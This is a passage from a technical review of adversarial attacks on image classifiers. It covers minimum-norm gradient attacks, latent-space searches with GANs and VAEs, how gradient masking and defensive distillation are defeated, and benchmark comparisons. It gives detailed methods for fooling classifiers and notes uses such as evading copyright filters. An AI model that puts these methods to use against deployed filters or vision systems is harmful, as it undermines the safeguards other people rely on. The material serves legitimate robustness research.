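# Adversarial Examples from Smallest Perturbations and from Searches on the Data Manifold

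## What separates a smallest-perturbation search from a search on the data manifold?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier mislabels but that careful human judges would label easily. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images, and there are two families of methods for finding them. One starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a very small change to its pixels that changes the label the classifier gives. The other uses a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling those in a dataset, and searches its outputs for one that the classifier mislabels.

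*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) shows the same handwritten digit altered by two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount, covered the digit with faint, random-looking noise that no pen would leave. The paper's own method added no noise. It slightly thickened the bottom stroke and thinned the one above it, producing a digit that somebody might well have written. The classifier labelled both altered versions "2".

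### Basic terms

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed list of labels. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, x is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, one per pixel. The true label of x is the one that careful human judges, or a known data-generating process, would give it. The classifier's loss is a number that grows as the classifier assigns the true label a lower probability. An attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and how quickly.

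Computing that gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's internals. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines black-box access as a setting in which attackers do not know the system's details but may submit inputs and see the labels, sometimes only a limited number of times.

A norm measures the size of a change. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank changes differently. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, whereas turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 under both. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size stays below a fixed limit, usually written ε. A minimum-norm attack looks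 for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. A fixed-budget attack sets ε in advance and raises the loss as much as possible within that limit. Both attacks search close to an original image.

A generative model g turns a short vector z, the latent code, into an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which maps images to codes, with a decoder, which maps codes back to images. Zhao and colleagues used 64-number codes for 784-pixel images of digits.

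*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) gives the standard geometric account of g's outputs. The codes fill a space Z of d dimensions, and images have D dimensions, with d far below D. Under mild smoothness conditions, the set g(Z) of all images that g can output is then a smooth d-dimensional surface inside the image space. Researchers often call this surface the data manifold. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data concentrate near some such surface.

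g(Z) is an approximation of the manifold of real images that a network has learned from samples, since nobody can observe that manifold directly. An on-manifold adversarial example lies on the real manifold or, in practice, on such an approximation. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, acknowledge that some images from their learned models, including a misshapen letter "A", do not strictly belong to the real manifold.

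### Two sets, one inside the other

Gilmer and colleagues observed that the literature had no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They adopted a broad one, under which any input counts if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put the difference between small perturbations and everything else in formal terms. Let O be the set of all images that look realistic to people, and let o be an oracle, standing for human judgement, that gives each image in O its true label. Let T be a set of labelled test images. The two definitions then read:

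- Perturbation-based adversarial examples: A_p = { x in O : some x′ in T satisfies ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }
- Unrestricted adversarial examples: A_u = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

A member of A_p must be within distance ε of a test set image that has the same true label and that the classifier labels correctly. A member of A_u only has to be a legitimate image that the classifier gets wrong. Every member of A_p meets that condition, so A_p is a subset of A_u. The restriction to O excludes "fooling images", which are noise patterns that a classifier confidently assigns to a class although people see nothing in them.

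Because of this inclusion, a proof that a classifier makes no mistakes within ε of its test images does not rule out mistakes in the rest of A_u. Song and colleagues found errors there in classifiers with such proofs.

On-manifold adversarial examples form another subset of A_u. The definitions allow this subset to overlap with A_p, so a change of stroke width that fit within ε would belong to both. How often the smallest perturbations stay near the manifold is an empirical question, and Stutz and colleagues found that they leave it. A_u also contains images that can be found without a generative model. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists rotations, shifts and guess-and-check among the ways to find them.

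Some later authors use "unrestricted" more narrowly. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found the existing definitions imprecise and proposed one in which an attacker transforms an existing image in a way that no pixel norm characterises. People must still give the result its original label, the classifier must not, and people must rate it as no more modified than genuine images, within a stated tolerance. This excludes images that a generator makes from scratch, which Song and colleagues set out to construct. Song and colleagues' wider definition is more useful here because it covers both families of attack.

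### Why closeness can stand in for a human label

The definition of A_p requires o(x) = o(x′), so checking it requires the true label of the altered image x. The norm limit keeps the perturbation small, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the assumption that a tiny perturbation does not normally change an image's class. Under this assumption, x has the same label as x′, which comes from a labelled dataset, so an evaluation can cover thousands of altered images without a person looking at any of them.

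The limit on the perturbation must keep the change too small to turn one kind of object into another. Whether it does depends on the dataset and on ε. The change can still be visible, and Gilmer and colleagues note that the perturbations in more recent work were usually large enough to see.

A newly generated image has no nearby labelled image to take its label from, so researchers must check both whether it belongs to the task's domain (validity) and whether its true label is the intended one (label preservation). Song and colleagues checked both by paying five crowd workers to label each image, with an option for images that fit no class, and took the majority vote as the true label.

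Brown and colleagues set a stricter rule for a proposed contest on pictures of birds and bicycles. An attack would succeed only if every human judge agreed that the image was unambiguously one of the two and the model confidently gave the other label. Models could abstain on doubtful inputs but had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. Ambiguous pictures therefore could not count against a model, but every submission needed a panel of judges.

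A generator can also help establish an example's true class. Song and colleagues used one that takes the desired class as an input, and Stutz and colleagues trained a separate model for each class, so anything the "5" model produces is presumably a 5. How reliably this holds depends on the quality of the generator.

Stutz and colleagues also included the requirement in their definition. For an image with true label y, an on-manifold adversarial example x̃ must satisfy f(x̃) ≠ y while p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′, where p is the true distribution of the data. The condition on p serves the same purpose as ε in A_p. It is needed because a path along the manifold can lead from a "5" to a "6", and a classifier that labels the end of that path "6" is correct. For real images p is unknown, so the condition can be approximated but not routinely checked.

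Gilmer and colleagues offer a reason to give up the norm limit despite this extra trouble. They argue that real attackers seldom face one. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or add a border, because viewers who pay nothing will tolerate the changes. Song and colleagues describe someone making a stop sign from scratch, with a different font or size, so that drivers recognise it but a car's vision system does not.

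### Which images are searched, and how

The term "gradient-based" describes how an attacker searches, while "generative" describes a tool that may or may not determine where the attacker searches. Writers often contrast the two terms, even though they describe different aspects of an attack.

Both searches look for a smallest change, but they measure it in different spaces. Szegedy and colleagues minimise ‖r‖₂, the size of a pixel change r, subject to f(x + r) = l for some chosen wrong label l, and their search may return any image. Zhao and colleagues minimise ‖z̃ − I(x)‖, a distance between codes, subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x), where G is a generator and I is an "inverter" network that maps an image to its code. Their search can return only images that G outputs.

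Zhao and colleagues search for a code without using the classifier's gradient. They sample codes at random around the original's code, decode them, submit the images to the classifier and keep the nearest code that changes the label. But a generator is differentiable, so an attacker with white-box access can backpropagate the loss through the classifier and then the generator to the code. Song and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues both do this, and Stutz and colleagues say that using the gradient is how their method differs from that of Zhao and colleagues.

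The reverse combination also exists, in generator networks that output small noise. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained a network that turns a random vector of ten numbers into a pattern that can be added to almost any photograph. Its last layer squashes and scales each value so that no pixel changes by more than 10. One term in the training loss lowers the classifier's confidence in its original answer, and another pushes the patterns apart so that the network does not keep producing the same one. They trained generators for seven classifiers, and on 50,000 test photographs the patterns changed the classifiers' answers in 78% to 96% of cases. Mopuri and colleagues use the phrase "manifold of adversarial perturbations" for a set of noise patterns, which is unrelated to the manifold of real images.

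*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents AdvGAN, which fits the noise to each image. A generator takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), and a discriminator compares x + G(x) with real images. Training penalises G(x) when its L2 size exceeds a set bound, and the tests used L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the attack "semi-whitebox" because training requires access to the classifier but producing further examples does not. The trained network made 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately.

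Besides making the images look better, the discriminator raised the attack success rate (the share of attempts that yield an adversarial example) from 91.1% to 98.3% in one MNIST test. But AdvGAN's images are still originals plus bounded noise, so Song and colleagues class them with the perturbation-based attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise separates generators that obey a norm limit from those that produce unrestricted examples.

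| Images searched | Gradient steps for each new example | No gradient steps for each new example |
|---|---|---|
| Images close to an original, by a pixel norm | Pixel-space gradient search: Szegedy and colleagues; FGSM | Generator networks that output norm-bounded noise: NAG (Mopuri and colleagues), AdvGAN (Xiao and colleagues) |
| Images that a generative model can output | Gradient search over latent codes: Song and colleagues; Stutz and colleagues | Random sampling of latent codes: Zhao and colleagues |

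Random sampling appears only in the bottom row, probably largely because of the number of dimensions. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. This left the digits hardly readable, but a small network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Optimised changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of such networks to zero. Random sampling becomes a workable way to find errors when the search covers 64 latent values instead of 784 pixel values.

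Some attacks share features of both rows. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to search over the codes of a VAE, while penalising any pixel that differs from the original by more than 16/255. The resulting changes are smooth and spread over broad areas, unlike the fine-grained noise of pixel-space attacks. When one common network stood in for the classifiers under attack, the method changed their answer in 89.9% of cases on average, compared with 83.4% for the best competing method. Images can exceed the 16/255 limit because it is enforced only by a soft penalty, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

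A search over latent codes of length k can explore at most k dimensions. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) raises this limit to 2k by adding the difference between two generated images to the original, but the result is no longer guaranteed to lie on the generator's manifold. Other attacks put a norm limit on the latent code itself. Fazlija and colleagues classify these as unrestricted because such a limit ties an image to the data manifold but does not keep it close to the original in pixels.

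Smallest-perturbation and on-manifold searches therefore differ in the set they search. Either search can use gradients or generator networks.

### Early history

Researchers had long studied machine-learning security in areas such as spam and malware detection when Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, credits them with first showing that small perturbations could mislead deep networks on images. They also added such images to the training data, an early form of adversarial training, but the optimisation was too slow for this to be practical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced a much faster approximation, FGSM, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Carlini and Wagner developed stronger attacks for the L2, L-infinity and L0 norms (L0 counts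 the changed pixels) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The use of generator networks began in March 2017 with *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, in which Baluja and Fischer trained networks to output adversarial examples directly. Zhao and colleagues moved the search into latent space that October, and NAG and AdvGAN appeared within a few months. Song and colleagues first called their images "generative adversarial examples", then changed the name to "unrestricted" to distinguish their work from AdvGAN, which also used a generator but stayed within a norm limit.

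## How do gradient methods find the smallest change that flips a label?

A minimum-norm attack starts from an image x with true label y and tries to solve one optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here δ is the perturbation, and the condition on the pixels keeps the result a valid image. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. No formula gives the smallest perturbation for a deep network, because the boundary between its classes is irregular and lies in a space of thousands of dimensions. An exact formula exists for a linear classifier, and several of the methods below apply it repeatedly to a network.

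### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of the score. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is x = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. A perturbation that lowers the score by 8 reaches the boundary between the classes, and one that lowers it by any more than 8 flips the label.

Under the L2 norm, a step of length 1 lowers the score most, by ‖w‖₂ = 5, when it points directly against w. The distance to the boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest perturbation as −(s(x)/‖w‖₂²)w. In this example it is −(8/25)(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28), which moves the input to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 0.

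Under the L-infinity norm, each input can change by up to ε, so the best perturbation changes both by ε. This lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the distance is 8/7, or about 1.14. The L1 norm limits the total size of the changes, so the best perturbation changes only the input with the larger weight, and the distance is 8/4 = 2.

All three results are special cases of the Lp distance to the boundary, |s(x)|/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. No smaller perturbation can reach the boundary, because |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p by Hölder's inequality.

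With only two inputs, the perturbation is about as large as the inputs, but with many inputs it can be much smaller. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, and the score is 1. The weights sum to 100 in absolute value, so changing each input by 1/100 = 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary. With 100 inputs and the same weights, each input would have to change by 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows more generally that if n inputs have weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε.

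An attacker needs the gradient to choose the sign of each change, because the signs matter as much as the size. If each of the 10,000 inputs moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth of what is needed.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the L-infinity solution to a network as if the network were linear. With J for the classifier's loss, it computes

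x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

In the two-input example, ε = 1 moves the input to (2, 0), where the score is 1 and the label has not changed. Raising ε to 1.2 moves it to (1.8, −0.2), where the score is −0.4.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that FGSM gives the most damaging perturbation of its size for logistic regression, a linear model. With an ε of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the gradient is accurate only very close to x, so a single step may fail to flip the label. FGSM with the same ε still caused a deeper network to mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test digits.

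Goodfellow and his co-authors took this success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation by examining the linear pieces that make up a network's output along a line through an image. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, however, Carlini and Wagner found evidence that supports it. Between an image and its adversarial version, the raw score of the target class rose in a nearly straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 on test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two findings are compatible because a path can have many slight bends and still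 run close to straight. Attacks can therefore rely on the linear account even though it does not describe networks exactly.

FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, but an attacker can rerun it with smaller values of ε until it barely succeeds. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the result may still not be the smallest perturbation, because the search follows only the direction computed from the first gradient.

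### Repeating the linear step: DeepFool

DeepFool corrects the direction as it goes. For a classifier with two classes, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point.
2. Treat the score as linear and take the shortest step to the boundary of that linear approximation, using the formula above with the gradient in place of w.
3. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.

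In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose the score is s(x) = x² − 2 and the search starts at x = 3. The score there is 7 and its slope is 6, so the first step goes to 3 − 7/6 = 1.833. The next two steps reach 1.462 and 1.415, close to the boundary at √2 ≈ 1.414. Every step stops short of the boundary, so the score stays positive. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool often converges to the boundary without crossing it, so they multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

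With more than two classes, there are several boundaries the input could cross. For each competing class k, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between k and the current class by dividing the gap between their scores by the norm of the gap's gradient. It then steps towards the boundary with the smallest estimated distance, and chooses again at every step.

Each DeepFool step is the shortest for the current linear approximation, but the steps together may not be the shortest route to the real boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. In their tests, it found smaller perturbations than the alternatives of the time. On a small MNIST network, its average perturbation was 0.20 times the L2 norm of the image, compared with 0.25 for the method of Szegedy and colleagues and 1.0 for FGSM. DeepFool took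 110 milliseconds per image, the Szegedy method more than four seconds, and FGSM 20 milliseconds. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FGSM, which is designed for the L-infinity norm and had to use a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

### Turning the label into a penalty: Carlini and Wagner

Gradient descent cannot handle the condition f(x + δ) ≠ y directly, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty, minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss for the chosen wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* keeps this structure but chooses the penalty more carefully. For a target class t, the L2 version of the attack minimises

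‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g = max(0, the largest Zᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Zₜ)

The Zᵢ are the logits, the class scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities. The penalty g is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target class, and zero otherwise.

In the linear example, the weight c determines whether the search reaches the boundary. While the score is positive, g equals the score, so the minimum lies at δ = −(c/2)w until c is large enough to reach the boundary. With c = 0.5, the search settles at a score of 1.75, short of the boundary, because moving further would increase the distance term more than it reduced the penalty. With c = 0.64, it settles exactly on the boundary, at the same point (2.04, −0.28) as before. Any larger c gives the same minimum.

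The choice of c matters more for a network, because when c is too large, the first steps of gradient descent follow whichever direction lowers g fastest, regardless of distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They therefore search for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. They also restart from random points near the original, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

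They compared seven penalty functions, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. In one MNIST test, cross-entropy, the loss that most earlier work had used, gave an average perturbation of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for g. Cross-entropy did worse because a confident network's probabilities barely change near the original image. The gradient of the loss was about a millionth there and about a half near the adversarial image, so no single c could balance the two terms throughout the search. Logits change much more evenly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), another review, adds that g falls to zero once the target class scores highest, after which the search only has to reduce the distance.

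To keep each pixel in the valid range from 0 to 1, the attack writes it as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and searches over u. It then rounds the pixels to the 256 brightness levels of an image file. Some perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them, and in those cases Carlini and Wagner adjusted individual pixels until the label changed again.

### Faster searches: DDN, FAB and FMN

The search over c accounts for most of the attack's cost. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, a factor of about 65,000, so a value that suits one image may be useless for the next. Their attack, DDN, has no penalty weight. It keeps a current radius and alternates between two decisions:

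- **Direction.** Add a step of fixed length along the gradient of the loss to the current perturbation.
- **Norm.** If the current image already fools the classifier, shrink the radius by a factor 1 − γ. Otherwise enlarge it by 1 + γ. Then rescale the perturbation to the new radius and clip the pixels to their valid range.

In the linear example the direction is correct from the start, so only the radius has to adjust. With a starting radius of 1 and γ = 0.05, the radius first passes the boundary at 1.6 on the tenth step, when it reaches 1.629. It then moves back and forth across the boundary. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful perturbations shrink slowly, and by step 24 the smallest has size 1.6006. DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found.

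Rony and colleagues report that DDN achieves results comparable to those of Carlini and Wagner's attack in as few as 100 steps. DDN took less than ten minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while the older attack took more than 35 hours. At that speed, DDN could also supply the new examples that adversarial training needs throughout a run.

DDN covers only the L2 norm. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB, a white-box minimum-norm attack for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. They report that it performed as well as or better than established attacks.

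*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which extends the adjustable radius to the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Within the current radius, FMN looks for the image that the classifier gets wrong with the highest confidence, and it adjusts the radius to bring that image closer to the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper on tuning the attack, describes FMN as starting with no perturbation and an infinite radius, so that the radius doesn't limit the first steps. Pintor reports that FMN finds smaller perturbations and converges faster than earlier L0, L1 and L-infinity attacks, and that its L2 results are about as good as the best.

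### From a fixed budget to a smallest distance

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the best-known fixed-budget attack, solves an easier problem than finding the smallest change. It repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and, if the result is outside the limit ε, moves it to the nearest point within the limit. For the L-infinity norm, this only means cutting each pixel's total change back to ε. Rony and colleagues explain that this problem is easier because a limit on the size of δ defines a simple shape, whose nearest point is easy to find, whereas the set of images that a network mislabels has too complicated a shape for an attack to project onto.

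PGD keeps a perturbation within a budget ε but does not minimize it, so it may use the entire budget when a tenth would have been enough. Attackers can still use it as a minimum-norm attack by repeating it with different budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple search for this. The search doubles ε after each failure or halves it after each success until it has one budget that fails and a larger one that works, and then it repeatedly tests the midpoint between the two. Starting from an L-infinity budget of 1/255, an attack might fail at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeed at 4/255. Seven more runs would then narrow the answer to within 1/64 of a brightness level.

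The search takes ten runs per image, so if the total number of steps is fixed, each run gets only a tenth of them. It also assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget will succeed at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, but it can fail for a weak attack. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get FGSM to fool the classifier on every image even with a very large ε.

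One run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every budget ε, whereas one PGD run gives it at a single budget. If the minimum-norm attack has found a distance d for each test image, the robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose d exceeds ε. Measuring the whole curve can matter when comparing classifiers, because Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found pairs of defended models in which the one more robust to small perturbations was less robust to larger ones.

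### Upper bounds and certified lower bounds

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 2, the smallest perturbation has a size of at most 2. The smallest perturbation could be much smaller, because the attack may have settled in a local minimum or stopped too early. Every distance an attack finds is thus an upper bound on the true minimum, and robust accuracy calculated from these distances is also an upper bound. More computation can lower these figures but never raise them, provided the attack keeps its best result.

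Scionis and colleagues use this to save effort. They reject a new defence early if it already looks weaker after a short attack than an established defence does after a long one, because a longer attack can only make the new defence look worse. The comparison is settled only for the attacks used, since a different attack might lower the established defence's curve and reverse the order.

A certified lower bound is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. One simple way to get one is to show that the classifier's score cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. A score of 8 then cannot reach zero at any distance below 8/L. For the linear example, L is exactly ‖w‖₂ = 5, so the certified distance is 1.6, which equals the true distance. For a deep network, the exact L is hard to compute, and a safe overestimate weakens the certificate. If the smallest provable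 L were 20, the same score of 8 would be certified only for distances below 0.4. If an attack on that network then found an adversarial example at distance 1.7, the true minimum could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes proofs of this kind as sound but substantially harder than attacks, and notes that all attempts up to 2016 had needed approximations. A wide gap between the attack's bound and the proof's bound may mean that the attack is weak, the proof is loose, or both. Only a proof can rule out a better attack succeeding where the current one failed.

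### When gradients mislead

Gradient-based attacks can fail badly on a classifier whose gradients are zero, random or otherwise uninformative, even when adversarial examples lie close by. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Suppose the two-input classifier first rounded each input to the nearest 0.1. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to an input would then leave the score unchanged, so the gradient would be zero and would give the methods above no direction to move in. But lowering both inputs by 1.2 would still flip the label, so the rounding would make the classifier hardly any more robust.

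Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, which softens its output probabilities, and then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities. The second network is then used without the division, which leaves unusually large gaps between its logits. With a gap of 200, the runner-up class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of the loss vanishes too. The defence cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks avoided the vanishing gradient by working on the logits and found adversarial examples for 100% of images.

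Rony and colleagues mention that masking can also come from processing steps that have no gradient, or from random elements that make the gradient unreliable. An attacker can often get around a step with no gradient by running the real classifier forwards but using a smooth approximation of the step to compute the gradient. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation. In the rounding example, the attacker would compute the gradient as if the inputs had not been rounded, and would recover the original w.

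Masking is particularly misleading for a minimum-norm attack because the attack still returns a distance. A large average distance can come from a robust classifier or from a search that lacked useful gradients. Removing the limit on the perturbation is a useful check. An attacker who may change every pixel freely can turn any image into one of another class, so an attack that still fails on some images is itself faulty. Cinà and colleagues record this unlimited success rate for every attack they test. Passing the check does not rule out masking, since an attack may succeed only at a needlessly large distance.

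### Comparing the attacks

Researchers who propose a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but their tests use different models, implementations and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, taking the code from six public libraries and from the original authors. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, most of which had some defence. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes and gradient computations. Code wrapped around each model counts the passes and saves the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return their last result even when an earlier one was better.

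To score an attack, they draw its curve of robust accuracy against ε and measure the area A underneath. A stronger attack has a smaller area. They also build a reference curve, with area A*, from the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. If ρ is the model's accuracy on unmodified images and ε₀ is the point at which the reference curve reaches zero, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

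An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 10 and A* = 4, an attack with an area of 4.5 scores (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 4), or 90%. The ranking uses each attack's average score over all models.

| Norm, on CIFAR-10 | Best minimum-norm attack | Best fixed-budget attack, with a search over budgets |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PGD-L0, 66.7% |
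| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| L-infinity | PDPGD, 90.8% | APGD with target classes, 97.6% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, σ-zero is a specialised L0 attack, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that also tunes the balance between distance and misclassification as it runs. On ImageNet, DDN again ranked first for L2, and APGD with target classes ranked first for L-infinity. A fixed-budget attack combined with a search over budgets can therefore find smaller perturbations than an attack designed to minimise them. It did so on both datasets for L-infinity, the usual norm in robustness research.

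The older methods did poorly. FGSM scored 62.9% for L-infinity even with the search over budgets, and one implementation of DeepFool scored 40.6% for L2. DeepFool used only about 250 forward passes because it stops once it crosses the boundary, without then shrinking the perturbation. Neither FAB nor Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the top five for any norm. Carlini and Wagner's attack was designed to take up to 200,000 steps, so the limit of 2,000 passes restricts it severely, and its low rank reflects its efficiency more than what it could find with unlimited time.

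Differences between implementations of the same attack were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. APGD scored 90.9% for L1 in its original code and about 26% in a widely used library. The library restarted the attack five times by default and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% for L2 and another library's version scored 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy, while the other version used a loss based on differences between logits, the same kind of choice that Carlini and Wagner had found to matter. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors, including one that made an implementation of FMN crash. A published distance therefore depends on the software as well as the attack, and a poor default setting can make a weak classifier look robust.

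The benchmark builds its reference curve from the results of the attacks it tests, so a score near 100% means that an attack is close to the best known result, which may still be far from the true minimum. One of the five CIFAR-10 models has a defence that obfuscates gradients. If that defence hindered every attack equally, they could all score well on that model.

No single attack reached 100% on average, which suggested that combining several would give smaller distances. Scionis and colleagues followed up in July 2026 with a new attack, APGD_min, and a method for choosing combinations. APGD_min keeps APGD's steps but adjusts the radius for each image during a single run. It sets the first radius with the linear formula from the start of this section, dividing by the appropriate norm of the gradient. Like FMN, it then shrinks the radius towards the smallest perturbation found so far after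 a success and expands the radius after a failure.

They then built ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding whichever run improved average optimality most per extra pass. They chose the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the ensembles matched or beat the optimality of AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for fixed-budget tests, on all 13 models for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity. Optimality slightly favours the ensembles because its reference curve came from the same seven attacks. Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets doesn't have this bias. On that measure, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models for L2, 10 for L1 and only 5 for L-infinity, where AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

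These scores are for whole ensembles, so they do not show how APGD_min would rank alone. Still, the selection procedure relied heavily on it. In the smallest ensembles, which had 4,000 passes, APGD_min received 2,900 for L1 and 3,200 for L-infinity, but only 1,600 for L2, where older minimum-norm attacks received the larger share. All seven attacks need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients.

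## How do methods search the latent space of a GAN or autoencoder?

In a latent-space search, the attacker changes a latent code, a generative model turns the code into an image, and the classifier labels the image. The results depend heavily on how the generative model learned to map between codes and images, which differs between GANs and variational autoencoders.

### How codes become images

A GAN's generator trains on random codes, usually lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After training, most such codes produce a plausible image. However, a standard GAN cannot map an existing image back to a code, so an attacker who wants to alter a particular photograph needs an extra step to find a code for it.

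A VAE learns both to encode an image as a short code and to decode that code back into an image. *ManiGen* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small colour image with 3,072 values that an autoencoder compresses to a code of 128 numbers. In a VAE, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code. Training samples a code from this distribution and decodes it. The loss grows with the difference between the decoded image and the original, and with the gap between the encoder's distribution and the standard normal distribution. The penalty on that gap keeps the codes of real images close together, so a small step from one of them usually reaches a code that the decoder can handle.

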